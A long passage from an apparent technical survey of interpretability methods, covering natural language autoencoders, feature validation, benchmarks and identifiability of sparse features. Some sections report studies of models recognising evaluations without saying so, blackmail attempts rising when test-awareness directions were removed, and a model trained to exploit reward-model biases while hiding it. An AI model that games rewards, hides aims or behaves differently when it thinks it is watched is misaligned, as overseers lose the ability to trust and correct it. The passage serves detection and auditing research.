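1. They take an activation h and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding.
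2. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. They calculate the error |h − ĥ|². Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

Copies of the model can't do this at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts and trained both parts on the summaries before starting the loop. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from ordinary language. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

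Their measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the average activation. Always guessing m scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders began at about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and finished at 0.6–0.8.

The reconstructor is more useful than the verbalizer for locating a concept in activation space. A researcher can edit one idea in a description, reconstruct a vector from each version, and take the difference between the two vectors as a candidate direction. The verbalizer doesn't define a region of the space. In principle, one could collect all the activations it would describe as French, but no formula gives the boundary, and the same activation can get a different description each time because the verbalizer samples its words at random.

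Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and changing related words, and added the resulting vector to the activation. About half the time the model ended the couplet with a mouse-related rhyme, though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not have this effect in Opus 4.6.

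### Invented statements

The reconstruction score measures a description as a whole, so a description can score well even if some of its statements are false. Suppose guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 1, and a description with three statements reduces it to 0.3, for a score of 0.7. If deleting the third statement leaves the error at 0.3, that statement adds nothing to the score and may be false. A false statement can even raise the score. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention, but the name still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history.

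The researchers first checked whether the wording of the descriptions hid a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

The second problem was that the descriptions contained invented details. A language model extracted their statements about the source text and checked them against it. A substantial share were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. Statements about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

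All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Statements about the model, such as "the model suspects a trick", can't be verified that way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to test them indirectly.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

The most important of these statements concern whether a model knows it is being tested. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

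They then tried to make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Adding a steering vector for test awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to test awareness, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule about 50 tokens. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

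The Jacobian lens gives partly independent support. Gurnee and colleagues used it to score Opus 4.6's activations by how strongly they promoted "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. Positions that the autoencoder had flagged for test awareness scored higher than unflagged ones about 85% of the time.

They also used the lens to intervene on Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. Removing the directions for about 30 tokens, such as "fake" and "scenario", cut the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The result is hard to interpret because the change also makes the model less likely to write those words, which could alter its decisions even if it still recognises the test.

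### Audits

Natural language autoencoders have been most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers could check. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before any plausible cue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

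A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its training included invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could question the model and use a natural language autoencoder identified the cause of this behavior without searching the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

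This success is weaker evidence about what the activations contained, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model. It had therefore also learned the invented documents and might have recalled them without using the activations. Two findings count against this explanation. Reward models didn't come up in the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer, which suggests that the activation mattered. And when Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same hidden aim, "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions, but never did in a model without the aim. The lens contains no information about the documents except what the model's own weights contribute to its directions.

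Gurnee and colleagues also gave an auditing agent either the lens or the autoencoder and asked it to judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder on four of six transcripts, but worse with the lens on the two that required more specific evidence. However, the correct answers came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, which gave that method an advantage.

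## Testing that a candidate stands for one concept and is used

Neurons, probes, latents and lens directions are only candidates until someone tests them, and the tests are the same however researchers found the candidate. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which is counting the cases where the candidate fires on ordinary data. Researchers can then compare it with candidates that ought to be meaningless, and finally run experiments that change the activation.

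### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 tokens. A candidate fires on 90 of those tokens and on 0.5% of the rest, which is about 500. Its recall, the share of the concept's occurrences it fires on, is 90%. But its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is only about 15% (90 of 590).

A researcher who reads the 20 strongest examples may see no errors, because the correct firings may be the strongest. If so, a higher threshold will help. A threshold that kept 60 of the hits and 10 of the false alarms would raise precision to 86% but lower recall to 60%. If the false alarms are as strong as the hits, no threshold will separate them.

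Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. If p is the share of tokens with the concept, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

With a hit rate of h = 0.9 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.005, precision is 15% when the concept appears in 0.1% of examples (p = 0.001) but 99% when it appears in half of them (p = 0.5). Many tests use equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, which would make this candidate look nearly perfect.

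The examples without the concept should include near misses, since random text seldom contains the cases most likely to produce false positives. Ronge and colleagues found such a case in public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, whose latents were labeled by a language model. A layer 29 latent labeled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", so it fired on mentions of coffins as well as coffee shops.

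They then turned the latent down and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a "coffin", while the altered one used other words instead, such as "casket". The latent's effect thus matched the token it fired on, but not its label. Someone who tested it only on prompts about coffee might have taken a similar result as proof of the label.

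Other labels failed in different ways. A latent labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another, labelled as representing climate change, fired on 96.67% of all tokens. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, so the researchers chose ten terms to match each label. Only two of the five sets of terms activated their intended latent more than the other four latents.

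Several labels held up, including one for regret and sadness. Ronge and colleagues were looking for faults and describe their examples as unrepresentative, so we can't tell from the study how common such faults are. We also can't always tell whether the label or the latent is bad. For example, the "coff" latent tracks something definite, but not a concept anyone was looking for.

### Comparison with meaningless candidates

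A large search can produce an impressive candidate by luck. Suppose a researcher has ten texts with a concept and ten without. A candidate unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 184,756 chance of scoring all ten texts with the concept above all ten without it, but a search through 32,768 such independent candidates has about a one in six chance of finding at least one that does. A fair test therefore compares the winner with the best of 32,768 random directions, not just one. Testing the winner on new texts also exposes a lucky result.

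Researchers can test the search method by shuffling the labels. They repeat the whole search with the shuffled labels and score the result on new texts, where it should do no better than chance. In a stricter version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe that predicts these labels on new texts has learned to recognise individual words, and it may have done the same with the real labels.

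A third comparison uses a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of those models. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

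A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. Given a description and some texts with marked tokens, it then judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

The control helps explain the result. A random network usually gives the same token similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can identify the token from them. A description such as "this token is 'coffee'" is easy to write and check. Most latents in the random networks were active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the trained networks' later layers responded to a wider range.

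The result therefore counts mainly against the interpretability score, since a high score doesn't establish that a network learned the feature in training. It doesn't show that the latents of trained or even random networks are meaningless, because the identity of a token is a real property of the input. Someone who claims to have found a latent for deception should show that it responds to deception in many wordings, and that a search of the untrained network finds nothing comparable.

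### Removing, adding and swapping

Everything so far concerns when a candidate is active. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activation. If w is the candidate's direction, with length one, they can make three edits to an activation a:

- Removal: a − (w·a)w, which sets the score to zero. Some researchers set it to its average instead.
- Addition: a + αw, which raises the score by α.
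- Swap: a + (w·s − w·a)w, which gives a the score of an activation s from another input.

Removal and addition can give different results, so trying only one can miss part of a candidate's role. In the loan example with two copies of the postcode signal, raising one copy far enough changes the score, so that copy is sufficient to affect the decision. Erasing the same copy changes nothing because the other remains, so the erased copy isn't necessary.

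Adding almost any large enough vector to a network's activations changes its output, so the test needs a control for size. One option is to add a random vector of the same length. Another is to adjust each vector until all of them disturb the network's output on unrelated text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did. The candidate should change the intended behaviour much more than the controls do.

Tests also need to vary the steering strength. When Ronge and colleagues turned up a latent for tennis by a factor of 1, the model changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At a factor of 2, it wrote about tennis. Testing at either strength alone would have been misleading about how precisely the latent controls the output.

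Side effects can be harder to notice. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steering by how much it shifted a model's preference between two fixed answers, and they acknowledge that this can't reveal damage to its free writing. Sparse autoencoders have a side effect of their own. If researchers replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, the output may change because of what the reconstruction left out. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow earlier work by Anthropic in adding the missing part back. Setting a latent with vector d from strength f to α then comes to

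a′ = a + (α − f)d,

so nothing else in the activation changes.

### A pathway that the network leaves idle

Even a well-controlled swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but the output does not depend on that unit. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

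An input of 1 has the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 has the activation (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first input's score along the third unit with the second's gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), the scores are 0.71 and 3.54, so swapping them adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the first input's activation. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

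This swap works as well as the first, although neither of its units carries the signal in normal operation. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the edit transfers part of that difference to the second unit, where it affects the output. No input to this network produces (3, 2, 1).

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in a multi-layer perceptron that earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after it. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, as a share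 of the original preference, and how often the swap made the model choose the other name.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
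| Only the part of that direction that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The perceptron has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activation space doesn't affect its output. That leaves plenty of room for directions like the one in the toy example. One warning sign is that swapping the whole activation didn't help, while swapping one direction within it did. Another is that most of the effect disappeared without the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

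Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how the network's representations are arranged. They also argue that a good direction can fail the check. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output through the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this part gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

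That figure comes from using the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a length of one, which makes the output 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 at that length, because with a single output both directions reduce to the same line. The check therefore can't distinguish them in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues themselves called the toy distinction artificial, since rotating the three units can exchange the roles of the two directions. The check can be more informative in GPT-2, whose perceptron has 768 output dimensions.

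The reply's other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues treat a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three that each removed half the preference would together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. The reply's objection is stronger here, because such a direction may do no more than produce the one answer it was fitted to.

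Geiger, who developed distributed alignment search and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about whether an idle pathway counts as part of how the network represents something. When the goal is to explain why a network gave a particular output, the pathway shouldn't count if no ordinary input activates it. A researcher can check this by comparing the edited activation with those from ordinary text. In GPT-2, the swap in the perceptron pushed that layer's output outside its usual range.

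### Benchmarks

Results for different methods are hard to compare when each study chooses its own concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested about a dozen methods on the same concepts. These came from existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test also included near misses, which used a related word in another sense.

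Detection scores are AUROC, for which chance is 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
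| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier distinction between reading a feature and writing it. Choosing latents with labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap between them and the best detector, so much of their poor detection came from wrong descriptions. This better detection didn't improve steering.

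A method that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Many of these concepts can evidently be detected from particular words, so scores around 0.94 are weak evidence that a method has found anything more abstract. Wu and colleagues also tested detection when only about 1% of texts contained the concept, and the ranking of methods changed little. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

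In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the benchmark had made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share best predicted. They calculated each score as if 1 post in 1,000 had the tag, to keep rare tags from distorting the comparison. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site, leaving out any pair with a rare tag or a latent that had little estimated effect on the output.

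At several sites, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model in that benchmark, and latents scored below 0.2. Prompting was still better. The comparison favours the latents, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts to suit them, while AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which suggests these tags were easier to work with. The study is good evidence that some latents steer well, but not that a researcher will find one for a particular concept.

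More surprisingly, the researchers also found that latents chosen only by when they fired steered almost as well as those also filtered for their effect on the output. In this case, careful evidence about when a latent fired was a good guide to its effect.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes a test that comes closer to measuring whether a network uses a candidate. It scores candidates by whether swapping them has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. Distributed alignment search did best on this test, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons.

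### Claims beyond the tested data

A candidate that passes a test on one set of prompts may fail on others. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer affects refusal |
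| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| For one prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have mattered in that run | Whether it would matter for other prompts |

Hits, false alarms and descriptions that predict when a latent fires belong in the first row. More data makes this evidence more precise but can't move it to the second row. Results from removal, addition and swaps belong in the second row when researchers report averages over many prompts.

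The third row covers claims about a single case, such as whether one applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode. Researchers must specify what stays fixed when they make the change. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims very hard to establish in practice, and they do not settle when a swap is enough to establish one.

None of the three levels covers new kinds of input by itself. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on data from a different source. To extend a claim to new kinds of input, researchers need either a reason to think the relevant part of the computation stays the same or a test on inputs that differ in the ways that matter. For refusal, the test could include new jailbreaks, other languages and longer conversations.

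In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so the figure reflects how claims were worded more than whether they were wrong. For example, a researcher who adds a vector to one layer and gets French replies to 200 English questions can report that result. Calling the vector "the model's representation of French" also implies that the model uses it when reading French and that no other vector would have worked as well.

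## Whether the data single out one set of features

Two different vectors can pass all the same tests for when a vector is active and what it affects. Features are identifiable if only one set fits both the data and the researchers' assumptions. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in the order of the features, or in how they divide a feature's size between the length of its vector and the strength of its activation.

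### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose a network takes pictures of single objects as input, each with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. One layer represents an object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape. All 20 vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Researchers who don't know this could rebuild every activation exactly from either of two lists of vectors.

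| | Separate colours and shapes | Combinations such as "red square" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the list | 20 | 100 |
| Active for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |

The latent for "red" is active on all red objects and nothing else, and the latent for "red square" is just as accurate for red squares. Swapping the "red" vector for the "blue" one, or the "red square" vector for the "blue square" one, can turn a red square into a blue one. Training a sparse autoencoder with 100 latents will favour the combinations, because they need fewer active latents and less total activation. With only 50 latents, separate colours and shapes would work better. The features it finds therefore depend partly on how many latents the researchers chose.

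The activations don't show which list the network uses, because two neurons in the next layer could receive the same activations and respond to different features. A neuron that computes c_red·a responds equally to all ten red shapes, so the latent for "red" describes it best. One that computes ReLU(c_red·a + s_square·a − 1) responds only to red squares, so the combined latent describes it best.

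Counting bits doesn't single out one set of features either. Choosing 1 vector from 100 takes 6.6 bits, and choosing any 2 from 20 takes 7.6. But if a method already assumes that each object has one colour and one shape, it only has to choose one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, which also takes 6.6 bits.

The two lists do differ on new objects. If the training pictures include no purple triangles, the list of combinations has no vector for them, but they can still be rebuilt exactly from the list of separate colors and shapes.

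### Four objections to studying one layer alone

In 2025, critics argued that methods that decompose a single layer's activations may find features of the activations instead of the features the network computes with. One of their four objections was that these methods can miss composition, as with the colours and shapes.

Another was that activations can contain patterns that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still follow a version of that curve, and an autoencoder may use many latents to represent it. Shi and colleagues review a similar case from an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024). A standard sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although changing the activation along that direction at tokens after the first barely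 affected the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output and later activations used two latents for that cluster.

Even when the network uses a pattern, the learned list may divide it up differently from the network. An autoencoder with 500 latents could cover a curve with 500 short segments, while the network might use only 100 directions, which describe most of the curve more coarsely but give finer detail where later layers need it. In sparse training, the loss can also be lower for a list with more features than the data contain. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, giving two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a random list of 1,000 vectors had a lower loss than the best list of two.

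The critics' remaining objection was that computing a function leaves by-products in the activations. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds the first neuron's output to twice the output of each of the others.

| x | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The network approximates x², and only the score along (1, 2, 2) affects its output. A decomposition of the activations might instead return latents for "x is above 1" and "x is above 2", which look meaningful but are only steps in the calculation. With one output, we can read the right direction from the next layer's weights. Finding the right directions is much harder when a layer computes thousands of functions with shared neurons.

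Defenders of these methods accept such examples but dispute how much they matter. Interventions can show that a network does not use a pattern, because changing the pattern then has no effect. A list of features at the wrong level of detail can still be informative, since the effects of "red square", "red circle" and the other red combinations together give the effect of red. These defenders see finding concepts that a person can understand at all as the main achievement.

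The critics reply that the network's raw neurons also contain all the information, so a list of features isn't good just because the right features can be reconstructed from it. And if researchers need later layers to find the features, one layer's activations were not enough, as the critics originally claimed. Transcoders and crosscoders use several layers, but their sparsity rule still favours combinations. If a network merely rotated a curve from one layer to the next without using it, a crosscoder would still find the curve. The critics don't regard their examples as proof that the approach must fail.

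Some researchers decompose the weights instead, because the weights determine the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model with about 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use grew with the number available, so the weight components depended less on the researchers' choice of size. But the method didn't fully identify which components mattered, because removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant ones changed the output drastically.

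### What recovery theorems assume

Sparse data can single out one list of features under strict conditions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove this for activations that are sums of feature vectors with strengths of zero or more. They assume that:

- each activation contains only a small, fixed number of features;
- a feature's average strength is substantial when it is present;
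- no two features occur together often;
- the feature vectors are nearly at right angles.

Under these conditions, there is a smallest list of features. Any other list that meets the conditions either nearly matches it or splits some of its features into several vectors that add up to the originals. The theorem allows more features than dimensions, and researchers don't need to know the number of features in advance.

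The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With n features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, which is 6.25% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million. In artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the share approached the limit. Real text easily exceeds the 0.1% limit, since far more than one in a thousand texts about the Golden Gate Bridge mention San Francisco. Recovery might still be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

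The condition on angles depends on the choice of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that an invertible linear map can change the angles in a layer without changing the network's output, if the next layer's weights undo the map. Such a map could put the earlier vectors for "cat" and "happy", which are 53 degrees apart, at right angles. In a small digit classifier, a map of this kind left every prediction the same but changed the cosine similarity between activations by 0.13 on average. Anyone who assumes near-right angles or matches vectors by cosine similarity therefore also assumes that the network's original coordinates are the right ones.

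Even if the data single out one set of features, an autoencoder may not find it. Cui and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best autoencoder recovers the features when they are so rare that two almost never occur together. When features are more common, it can even rank their strengths in the wrong order. In one example, the features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 because the network stores the last two in opposite directions.

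### Features that always occur together

No amount of data can separate two features that always occur together with equal strength. Suppose their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every activation is then a multiple of their sum, (1, 1). The vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) have the same sum, so they fit the data equally well, as does a single latent along (1, 1).

If the two strengths vary independently, the activations spread between the two directions and one latent is no longer enough. But many other pairs of vectors, such as (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), can rebuild the same activations with both latents active. Inputs with only one of the features would help distinguish the correct pair, because that pair would need only one active latent to rebuild them.

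More text in which two concepts always appear together doesn't help distinguish them. The classifier that confused professors with men had the same problem, and only biographies of female professors and male nurses revealed it. An intervention can show that a network treats two directions differently, but it can't show which direction represents which concept without text in which the concepts appear separately.

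### Agreement between training runs

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers often check whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn the same latents. If two runs learn different latents, they can't both have found the one correct set.

Reported agreement between runs varies with the training method and the measure. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the latents in an autoencoder with 3,072 latents matched a latent from a second run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Chen and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, and found that top-k autoencoders agreed least from run to run. Their own method, which adjusts how often latents fire, was more consistent, but the older penalty on total strength was more consistent still in three of four comparisons.

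In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured two kinds of agreement between runs. They paired the latents from two runs and calculated the average cosine similarity of the paired vectors. They also measured the overlap between the latents active on the same input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. With 40 active latents per run, an overlap of 0.4 means that the runs share about 23 of them.

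Two runs can learn the same vectors but use them differently. If both learn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), one run might rebuild (1, 1) from the first two vectors and the other from the third alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some lists of vectors, accurate reconstruction always leaves some ambiguity of this kind.

They tried to increase agreement with three changes to a top-k autoencoder, adding one at a time. First, they allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two with opposite vectors. Then they penalised overlap between latents likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimates over five steps. The table shows vector similarity and active-latent overlap for artificial data and for Pythia-160M, a small language model.

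| Version | Artificial: vectors | Artificial: active latents | Pythia: vectors | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The final version agreed almost perfectly on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. On Pythia it agreed less than the ordinary top-k autoencoder, although it rebuilt the activations most accurately. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The versions that agreed more on Pythia were no better at recognising named concepts, as all four had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

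The theorem guarantees that both kinds of agreement are close if reconstruction error is low, latents that occur together are nearly at right angles, and the data contain enough different combinations and strengths. The experiments suggest that autoencoders trained on real activations don't yet meet all three conditions.

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the latents were the network's own features. Two runs with 100 latents would both learn the colour-shape combinations, even if the network used colour and shape separately. Agreement can also come from the training procedure. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the reported stability of one autoencoder design came from starting every run from the same point.

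Disagreement between runs can also be less serious than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which the latents that reappeared between runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly responded to rare surface patterns and lay in subspaces that did reappear. Two runs may therefore recover the same subspace but represent it with different directions.

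### The theory of atomic features

In 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that language models have one underlying set of features, which they call atomic. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K vectors from a list of M, each scaled by a strength, and that the vectors are spread out enough for the strengths to be recoverable. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in strength, no comparable list can rebuild all the activations using fewer than K vectors for each. A list with fewer than M vectors must sometimes use at least 2K of them.

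In the example of colours and shapes, if their strengths never vary, the 100 combinations satisfy the theorem with K = 1. The theorem does not rule out the 20 separate vectors, which form a smaller list with twice as many active at once. Under the theorem, "red square" would therefore count as atomic, even if every later neuron read colour and shape separately. If colour and shape varied in strength independently, one combined vector could no longer represent every red square. The theorem thus singles out a sparse description of the activations, which later layers may or may not use.

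Real autoencoders usually have fewer latents than there are features. A second theorem implies that they should still recover the most common features, provided that the number of active latents is right and no feature always accompanies another. The guarantee is weak. If features' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, increasing the number of latents from 4,096 to 131,072 multiplies the guaranteed number of recovered features by only about 5.7. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

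A third theorem covers broad features that are active whenever a narrower one is. If the broad feature has strength p and vector v, and the narrow one has strength q and vector w, then

pv + qw = (p + λq)v + q(w − λv)

for any λ of zero or more. Both descriptions have each feature active on exactly the same inputs, but the narrow feature's vector differs. The data can therefore determine when features are active without determining all their directions.

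Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on embedding models from Google and Nvidia. The first was that larger autoencoders should keep many features found by smaller ones, which fits the earlier finding that about 70% of vectors persisted. The second was that autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of vectors had a match across datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance. The third was that large autoencoders should recover both broad and narrow features. For word beginnings, cities and species, one of the two largest sizes gave the best recovery at every level, from broad to narrow.

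The theory explains many of the unmatched latents as "molecules", or blends of atomic features that should separate as autoencoders grow. Some evidence supports this. The median cosine similarity between vectors for related word beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. But when the researchers analysed the blends, they used latents from their largest autoencoder as stand-ins for the atoms, and those latents could also be blends.

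These results are evidence that latents aren't arbitrary, but they don't establish that the models use the latents to compute. The Google and Nvidia autoencoders shared about 11,000 of their 131,072 latents, counting latents as shared when their activity correlated at 0.7 or more. Both models had processed the same texts, so some shared latents could reflect patterns in the texts that neither model used.

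### Several vectors for one concept

A search that finds a genuine vector for a concept may still miss others. A plain sum of features can't represent order, since "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" contain the same words. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss ways in which a network could represent such relations. One is to store a pair of items as

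z = x + Ay,

where x and y are the items' vectors and A is a matrix that marks the second position. Each feature vector v then has a counterpart Av, so an autoencoder would find twice as many vectors as there are concepts. They call the duplicates echo features.

Attention could produce something like this by adding information about the previous word to each word's activation. The model would then have one vector for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word is toxic". A probe trained at a harmless final word might find only the second. Subtracting the second vector could fail to make the model less toxic, because the first would remain and might affect the next word more.

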